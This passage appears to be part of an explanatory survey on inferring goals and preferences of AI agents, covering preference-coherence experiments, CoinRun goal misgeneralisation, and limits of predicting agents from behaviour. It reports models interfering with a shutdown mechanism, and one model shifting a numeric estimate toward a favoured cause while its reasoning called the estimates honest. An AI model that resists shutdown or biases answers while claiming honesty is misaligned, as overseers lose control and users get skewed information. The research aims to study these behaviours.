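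The pass rate is hard to interpret because flat curves pass too. A model that chose at random on every trial would pass on fewer than one curve in 500. But a model that always chose the first option, without reading either, would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every step and pass on all 3,000 curves. Ajayi and colleagues also report how often a model's choices showed a statistically significant trend across the steps. They use this to check that models with low pass rates were responding to the steps at all, but it also helps identify models with many flat curves.

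| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, without reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
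| GLM-4.5 before any fine-tuning | 10.1% | 87.4% |

The model that passed most often was also the one whose choices least often depended on the step. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Such choices can be coherent, since someone may care more about ending a famine than about any lake, however clean, but a comparison tests little if the choice would be the same at every step.

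The strict rule exaggerates the incoherence at the other end of the table. The unrefined version of GLM-4.5 passed on only a tenth of its curves, yet a curve that never falls fitted its win rates about as well as any in the table, so most of its failures must have been small dips. An agent with steadily rising preferences could also fail by chance. If its true chance of choosing one step were 50% and the next 60%, 20 trials of each would show a dip about 21% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for most of the models in this experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could, and the models' answers to a given comparison were mostly one-sided.

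Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points. Reasoning also made significant trends rarer in all three, so flatter curves may account for part of the gain. For GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

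### Models that must do what they choose

A model that says it prefers a kayak doesn't have to use one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work. A third offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, and models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like writing metaphors.

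Economists use real consequences to give people a reason to choose carefully. Requiring a language model to perform the task it chooses gives it such a reason only if it prefers some tasks to others. The requirement does rule out one kind of error, in which a model says it would choose one task but would do the other if it had the chance.

In the experiment with questions, each model faced 900 pairs, and more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. But many models strongly favoured either the first option or the second, regardless of what the options were. After Wang and colleagues excluded the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, excluding seven models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be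 chance.

The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured whichever of two equally good professional tasks was listed first by odds of 257 to 1. Even if it preferred the task listed second by 10 to 1, it would choose the one listed first 96% of the time. Because the experimenters put the options in random order, such a model's choices look like coin tosses, and nearly a quarter of its triples will be cycles.

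Wang and colleagues count these cycles as incoherence whether they come from position or from the tasks. But "always take the first option" is a completely consistent rule, and the cycles disappear if we treat "this task, in first place" and "this task, in second place" as different options. We can test that description by swapping the options, and for some models it fails as a general account. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the second option by about 3 to 1 when choosing questions, but the first by about 7 to 1 when choosing professional tasks.

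*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that changing the wording can also reverse a choice. The study asked models about general principles, then gave them specific cases. For GPT-4.1, the probability of following a principle differed between the two by 37 percentage points on average. But some of these differences aren't contradictions. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The specific case tells the model that it is an attractive man called Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model could say that most people put money first and that Peter doesn't. Gu, Wang and Han add that the specific cases are hypothetical, so they don't reveal preferences in the economist's sense.

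Wang and colleagues mention two other attempts to go beyond stated preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which earning the maximum number of points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences directly and found only moderate internal coherence.

### Stable rankings with unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, and to answer with a single letter. A language model scores every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential rule. Its choices within a single prompt therefore fit Boltzmann choice exactly, whatever the scores are.

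That fit is as easy to get as the one the sceptic's recipe produces, because the network computes new scores for every prompt. We can test whether the scores are utilities by requiring them to stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Suppose portfolio A scores 2 and portfolio B scores 1, so the odds of choosing A over B are 2.7 to 1. If adding a third portfolio, worse than both, raises A's score to 3 and leaves B's unchanged, the odds become 7.4 to 1. The model's choices still fit the exponential rule in each prompt, but no fixed utilities explain both sets of odds.

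The models failed this test to very different degrees. They scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means that adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. When the two options were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one of the two positions.

The models did much better on tests of ranking. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and cycles were rare, though eight of the 12 models had some. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, their scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. If a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, choosing at random between the first and third would have been consistent with those preferences only half the time. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. In these tests, they presented each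 pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. Asking a model only once leaves that effect in, though it should matter only when the options are close.

Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. If μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, it is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. The estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. With a β of 0.003, the risky portfolio is better, by 7.9 to 4.6. With a β of 0.011, the safe one is better, by 3.6 to −3.1. This attribution therefore says something definite about what each model will choose, and a model could turn out to choose otherwise.

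### What the four views make of the results

To a revealed preference theorist, the average worm maximises utility in the same sense as a careful shopper, even if the worm is only following a smell. Katzen and colleagues agree that this kind of consistency neither requires reasoning nor shows that any has taken place. A bigger problem for the theorist is that no individual worm passed a test, because each worm faced only one budget and testing consistency takes more than one choice.

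An instrumentalist would ask what the utility function adds to a plain description of the worm's movements. In this experiment it adds nothing, as we can show by working out what a maximiser would do. Katzen and colleagues fitted a function that economists often use for shoppers,

U = (βH^ρ + (1 − β)M^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where H and M are the amounts of the better and the medium food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ says how readily one food can replace the other. Let r be the logarithm, to base 10, of the medium food's price divided by the better food's price. If ρ is positive, a worm that maximises U will spend this share of its pumps on the better food:

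1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(r − r₀)/k)), with k = (1 − ρ)/ρ and r₀ = (1/ρ) × log₁₀((1 − β)/β).

If β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, for example, the share at equal prices is 69%. But the same formula describes the S-shaped curve that Katzen and colleagues had already fitted to the worms' choices without mentioning utility. Both descriptions have two adjustable numbers and make the same predictions for every pair of densities. To find out whether the worm has a goal in the instrumentalist's sense, an experimenter would need a case in which the two descriptions make different predictions. One could add the smell of the better food to the stream containing the worse food. A worm that only follows the smell would keep going there, while a worm that is after nutrition should learn to stop.

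Mentalists would want to know whether anything in the worm represents how good a food is. AWC is a poor candidate on present evidence, because its activity doesn't match the fitted utilities. But the worm has eleven other pairs of sensory neurons that respond to bacteria, and researchers can record from them and switch them off. A mentalist could also accept that the worm passes the consistency test without any such representation, because swinging its head back whenever the food gets worse will produce consistent choices.

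When a language model is consistent under one wording but not under another, we have to decide what counts as the same option. The sceptic can always make the model consistent by treating each wording as a different option, just as they can treat coffees bought on different dates as different goods. Revealed preference theorists can reply that the wordings mean the same thing only if they allow evidence about meaning as well as choices. They could follow Andrews and test each role separately, so that an economist and a retiree played by the same model count as two agents. But the order of two options isn't a role, and it would be odd to say that swapping them creates a new agent.

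An instrumentalist judges an attributed preference by whether it still predicts choices when the wording changes. After Buchanan and Foster cancelled out the effect of position, a preference for a higher return at lower risk predicted the choices of all 12 models. A preference for a particular lake over a particular library may stop predicting a model's choices as soon as someone describes a cleaner lake. So we could be justified in attributing the first preference to a model and not the second.

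For a mentalist, inconsistent choices don't show that the model has no preferences, because people who want something also choose inconsistently. The model may have one stable preference and sometimes misread the question, or different wordings may bring out different characters with different preferences. The model's scores for the letters A and B aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because each score reflects both the option's value and its position. Researchers would have to find an earlier state in the network that depends on the portfolio and not on its place in the list, and then test whether changing that state changes the choice under every wording.

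## Whether an inferred goal predicts behaviour in new situations

Two goals that fit everything an agent has done so far may still imply different behaviour in a new situation. An artificial light, for example, would distinguish between the plankton's two possible goals. Tests like this need a situation that the existing record doesn't cover, so it matters how well we can predict behaviour in that situation from the record and from a goal inferred from it.

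### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an artificial agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, but an agent trying to "get the coin" and one trying to "go to the right-hand end" would make the same moves on every such level. An observer who initially considers the two goals equally likely will therefore still consider them equally likely after watching ten thousand of these levels.

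Langosco and colleagues then put the coin somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. Suppose the goals "get the coin" and "go right" start out equally likely, and an agent with either goal acts against it on one level in 20. After a single level on which the agent ignores the coin and runs to the end, "go right" is 19 times as likely as "get the coin".

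Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin. A few levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour can therefore give an observer more evidence about the agent's goal, and have more effect on its training, than thousands in which both lead to the same behaviour.

Moving the coin doesn't show exactly which goal the agent has. It might be trying to go right, or to reach the wall where the level ends. We would need a level that ends on the left to find out. The agent may not even have a single goal. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese, always placed near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes took the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They also found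 activations that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by changing them.

Arghal and colleagues ran a test of the same kind by putting useless keys in their mazes. A model whose only goal is to reach the goal square should be no more likely to take a route because it has a key on it.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* builds this kind of test into its definition of an agent, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square 90% of the time and on the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but there is ice on the ground, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. If it chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

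0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will choose right. But so will a mouse that just likes the right-hand square, and so will a clockwork toy that always turns right.

The experimenter can change where the cheese usually is, or how slippery the ice is.

| Change | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that likes the right-hand square | Toy that always turns right |
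|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | Left | Right | Right |
| The mouse slips three-quarters of the time | Left | Left | Right |
| Both | Right | Left | Right |

Moving the cheese distinguishes the first mouse from the second mouse and the toy, and making the ice more slippery distinguishes both mice from the toy. Making both changes at once would be worse for detecting the toy, because the two reversals cancel out for the mouse that wants cheese.

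The mouse must be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter has to keep the new arrangement in place over many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, without the mouse noticing, even a mouse that wants only cheese will go the wrong way.

For the same reason, a failure to adapt is harder to interpret than a change of policy. The mouse may not have noticed that its situation changed, or it may learn slowly. Even if the mouse does adapt, inferring its goal still requires an assumption about its decision rule, because a mouse that hates cheese and always makes the worst choice for its goal would adapt in the same way.

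The definition excludes some things that behave well only by chance. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, as if it wanted to stop the water. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so the definition does not count it as an agent. *Discovering Agents* objects that the comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues could classify the rock as an agent, because that comparison considers only what a system actually does.

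Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on where we draw its boundary. The thermostat in the rewired heating system is not an agent on this definition. But designers who knew about the new wiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. *Discovering Agents* makes a similar argument about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Most of them would adopt a different policy only if somebody retrained them, so the training process, rather than the trained system, counts as an agent.

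In CoinRun, this test gives different answers for the training process and the trained agent. If we change where the coin is and train again, the new agent goes for the coin, so the training process is directed at the coin. The original agent, without retraining, still runs to the right. An engineer who assumes that the original agent's goal is to reach the coin will mispredict what it does when the coin is moved.

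### How far one environment constrains the next

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer who already knows an agent's goal can predict about its behaviour in a new environment. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see how much utility each outcome brings, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts what each of its actions would lead to in the environment the observer has watched. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, this one knows the agent's goal but not its complete policy.

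In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its goal is to maximise the number of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can see which type a patient is.

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Normal | No | Yes |
| 3 | Normal | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
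| 5 | Normal | No | No |

The system chooses treatment B because it cures 60% of patients, while A cures 40%. Suppose the system now treats patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high value. Which treatment will it choose?

We can't tell. Only types 1 and 4 had high blood pressure to begin with, so nothing the system has learned shows how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were high. One model of the world that fits everything it has learned implies that 80% of patients on the second drug would recover with B and 20% with A. Another that fits equally well implies 40% with B and 80% with A. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses.

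The record does narrow things down a little. With B, types 1 and 4 recover, so the recovery rate must be between 40% and 100%. With A, only type 4 is sure to recover and type 1 is sure not to, so the rate is between 20% and 80%. In general, let p be the share of patients who had high blood pressure anyway, and let b and a be the shares who had it and recovered with B and A. The smallest possible advantage of B over A is

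(b − a) − (1 − p),

which in this case is (0.4 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.4), or −0.4. The largest is 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

We can predict an agent's behaviour when the new environment resembles what the agent often met in the old one. For example, suppose 80% of patients had high blood pressure anyway, b was 0.6 and a was 0.2. The smallest possible advantage of B would then be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the system would choose B whatever it believed about the remaining patients.

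Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions one at a time:

- **Slightly false beliefs.** If the system's predictions can be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, B's advantage in the original example could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.88.
- **Imperfect maximisation.** If the system reliably avoids an option only when another is better by some margin, B's advantage has to exceed that margin. An advantage of 0.2 would not be enough for a system that can overlook differences of up to 0.3.
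- **A slightly different goal.** Suppose the system has its own idea of recovery, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the doctors' measure shows that a patient has recovered. The guaranteed range for B's advantage is then −0.64 to 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two ideas are related, we can rule out nothing.

Watching an agent that has learned the effects of its actions in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make in a new situation. A vague warning widens that range. If the system learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any choice.

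Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the familiar environment. For example, by one definition, the medical system treats a patient fairly if it believes she would have done equally well as a member of another ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the system believing this, so behaviour alone can never show that it intends to be unfair. Behaviour also can't show that the system is close to fair by this definition.

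These are limits on what an observer can guarantee, so they allow for every model of the world that fits the data, including models that nobody would expect a doctor or an AI system to have. If we can assume something about how blood pressure and recovery are related, the range gets narrower, as Bellot and colleagues show. In practice we may often predict well in new environments, but only by making assumptions about how the agent generalises that we can't get from its past behaviour.

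### Ability and effort

A wrong prediction may also mean that the agent couldn't do what its goal required. The CoinRun agent clearly could have reached the coin, since it had reached thousands of them. A language model's abilities are often less clear, so Everitt and colleagues compared each model's score with the best score its abilities would have allowed.

The result would predict behaviour in new situations only if it carried over from one task to another. Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks with blocks. In the first, models had to find the two tallest blocks by taking noisy measurements. In the second, they knew the heights and had to plan how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, they also had to build the towers, despite random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of these demands. Models that made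 good use of their abilities in one task tended to do so in the others.

Two other signs of persistence were whether a model started again after its tower of blocks fell down, and how many measurements it took when its only task was to estimate a block's height. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm, so a model whose goal is an accurate estimate has a reason to keep measuring. These two signs and the scores broadly agreed. Prompts that urged models to try harder had only a moderate effect.

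These results suggest that models differ fairly consistently in how fully they pursue an assigned goal, at least in small tasks with blocks. But a score below 1 doesn't prove a lack of effort, because combining several skills may itself be a skill, which the separate tests of measuring, planning and building would miss. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

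### Preferences that do not become incentives

In those experiments, the goal came from the instructions. A harder test is whether the preferences a model expresses in one setting predict its behaviour in another when nobody tells it to act on them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, which is an excellent result by the usual standard for a predictive attribution.

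They then told each model that it was writing for a competition. If its essay won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Besides essays, the models wrote grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

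| What differed between the two prompts | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure could easily be due to chance, but the second shows that the models could write better essays and that the panel could tell when they did. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger differences in utility didn't lead to larger differences in quality, and that letting the models reason before writing made no difference. They conclude that a consistent ranking of outcomes isn't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

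The harmful outcomes in the last row complicate this conclusion. Developers had probably trained models to avoid these outcomes, and promising to fund them made the writing worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So an outcome mentioned in the prompt can affect how well a model writes. The experiment shows that a model's fitted ranking doesn't predict which outcomes will have this effect.

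The models' effort may also have depended on what they believed. A person can rank a lottery's prizes consistently and still not buy a ticket, because she doubts that anyone will pay out. A model that thought the competition was fictional, or that its writing wouldn't affect the result, would have no reason to try harder for an outcome it preferred. An experimenter could ask each model whether it expects the sponsor to pay, or use stakes that the model can check.

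### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that whether a language model's preferences predict its behaviour depends on the kind of behaviour. They showed five models pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72, and asked which one they preferred. They then tested in separate conversations whether the resulting rankings predicted the models' behaviour. The correlations here are between rankings, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

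| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on a reading test when correct answers earn money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relationship in two |
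| Longer tasks with web search and programming tools | No significant effect in any model |

The very high correlations for advice are the least surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to favour anyone, and a user who gets a refusal doesn't learn that a different recipient would have got an answer.

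Even the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy scored only slightly higher on the reading test for the recipients it liked most (89.5%) than for those it liked least (88.9%). Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. They warn that the longer tasks used only ten recipients per model and too few trials to detect a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results concern fairly automatic responses.

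Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found larger effects on questions whose correct answer nobody can easily check. One was how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user asked for the most accurate estimate possible but mentioned a bet: an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was the good one. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate stayed below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised it step by step to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest.

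Dietrich and List suggested that mentalists could gather evidence by asking agents for their reasons, but an observer who took this model's account at face value would have missed what was influencing the estimate.

In the giraffe task, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the same bias that those values were meant to explain. Their experiment with leisure activities tests prediction better. They asked models which activities they preferred, and in a separate conversation asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly.

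In a smaller exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The results may differ because some of the acts serve the preference more directly than others. Completing a transfer delivers the money, and moving an estimate past a threshold wins the bet, but a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition against unknown rivals. An experimenter could test this explanation by varying the odds of winning.

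Preferences can also carry over only partly to new situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers about possible outcomes, then used them to predict the final round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would take for itself. For some games and models, they were also wrong about its partner's payoff or the effect on the environment.

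Some failures of prediction may be the researchers' fault. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier comparisons of models' self-reports with their behaviour often used broad personality traits, which predict specific acts only weakly even in people. If we want to know whether Anna will go running on Tuesday, asking whether she intends to is more useful than asking whether she is conscientious. Similarly, a model's preference between saving people in two countries is only distantly related to how carefully it writes an essay.

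### Apparent self-preservation

The most disputed attributions of goals to language models are based on striking behaviour in a few scenarios. In 2025, researchers reported that some models, while working through a series of tasks, had interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. A model that wanted to keep running could be expected to do this, but so could a model that wanted to finish the tasks. The researchers had told the models to complete the tasks and had mentioned the shutdown, but had not made it fully clear which should take priority.

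Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore repeated the test with instructions that said allowing the shutdown took priority, and the interference disappeared. This is what we would expect if the models had been trying to follow ambiguous instructions. A model with a strong desire to keep running should have interfered anyway, unless it cared even more about obeying. The original group responded with further experiments, in which some models still interfered despite being told not to.

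Those later results suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, but they don't establish a desire to survive. A model might have such a strong tendency to finish tasks that it neglects other instructions. To tell these two goals apart, we could announce the shutdown after all the tasks are done, or let another copy of the model finish them. A model whose only goal is to complete the work would then have no reason to interfere with the shutdown.

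Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research of this kind more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, and argued that both relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits. In a famous case from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what else she signed near water and near birds.

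A defender of the research on AI systems can reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, and that we may want to prevent the act whatever caused it. That is a good reason to publish such cases, but it doesn't support any particular account of what the model wanted. The study by Slama and colleagues, of which Summerfield was a senior author, is closer to what the critics ask for, because it measured the models' preferences separately from the behaviour those preferences were supposed to predict, and registered some of the predictions in advance.
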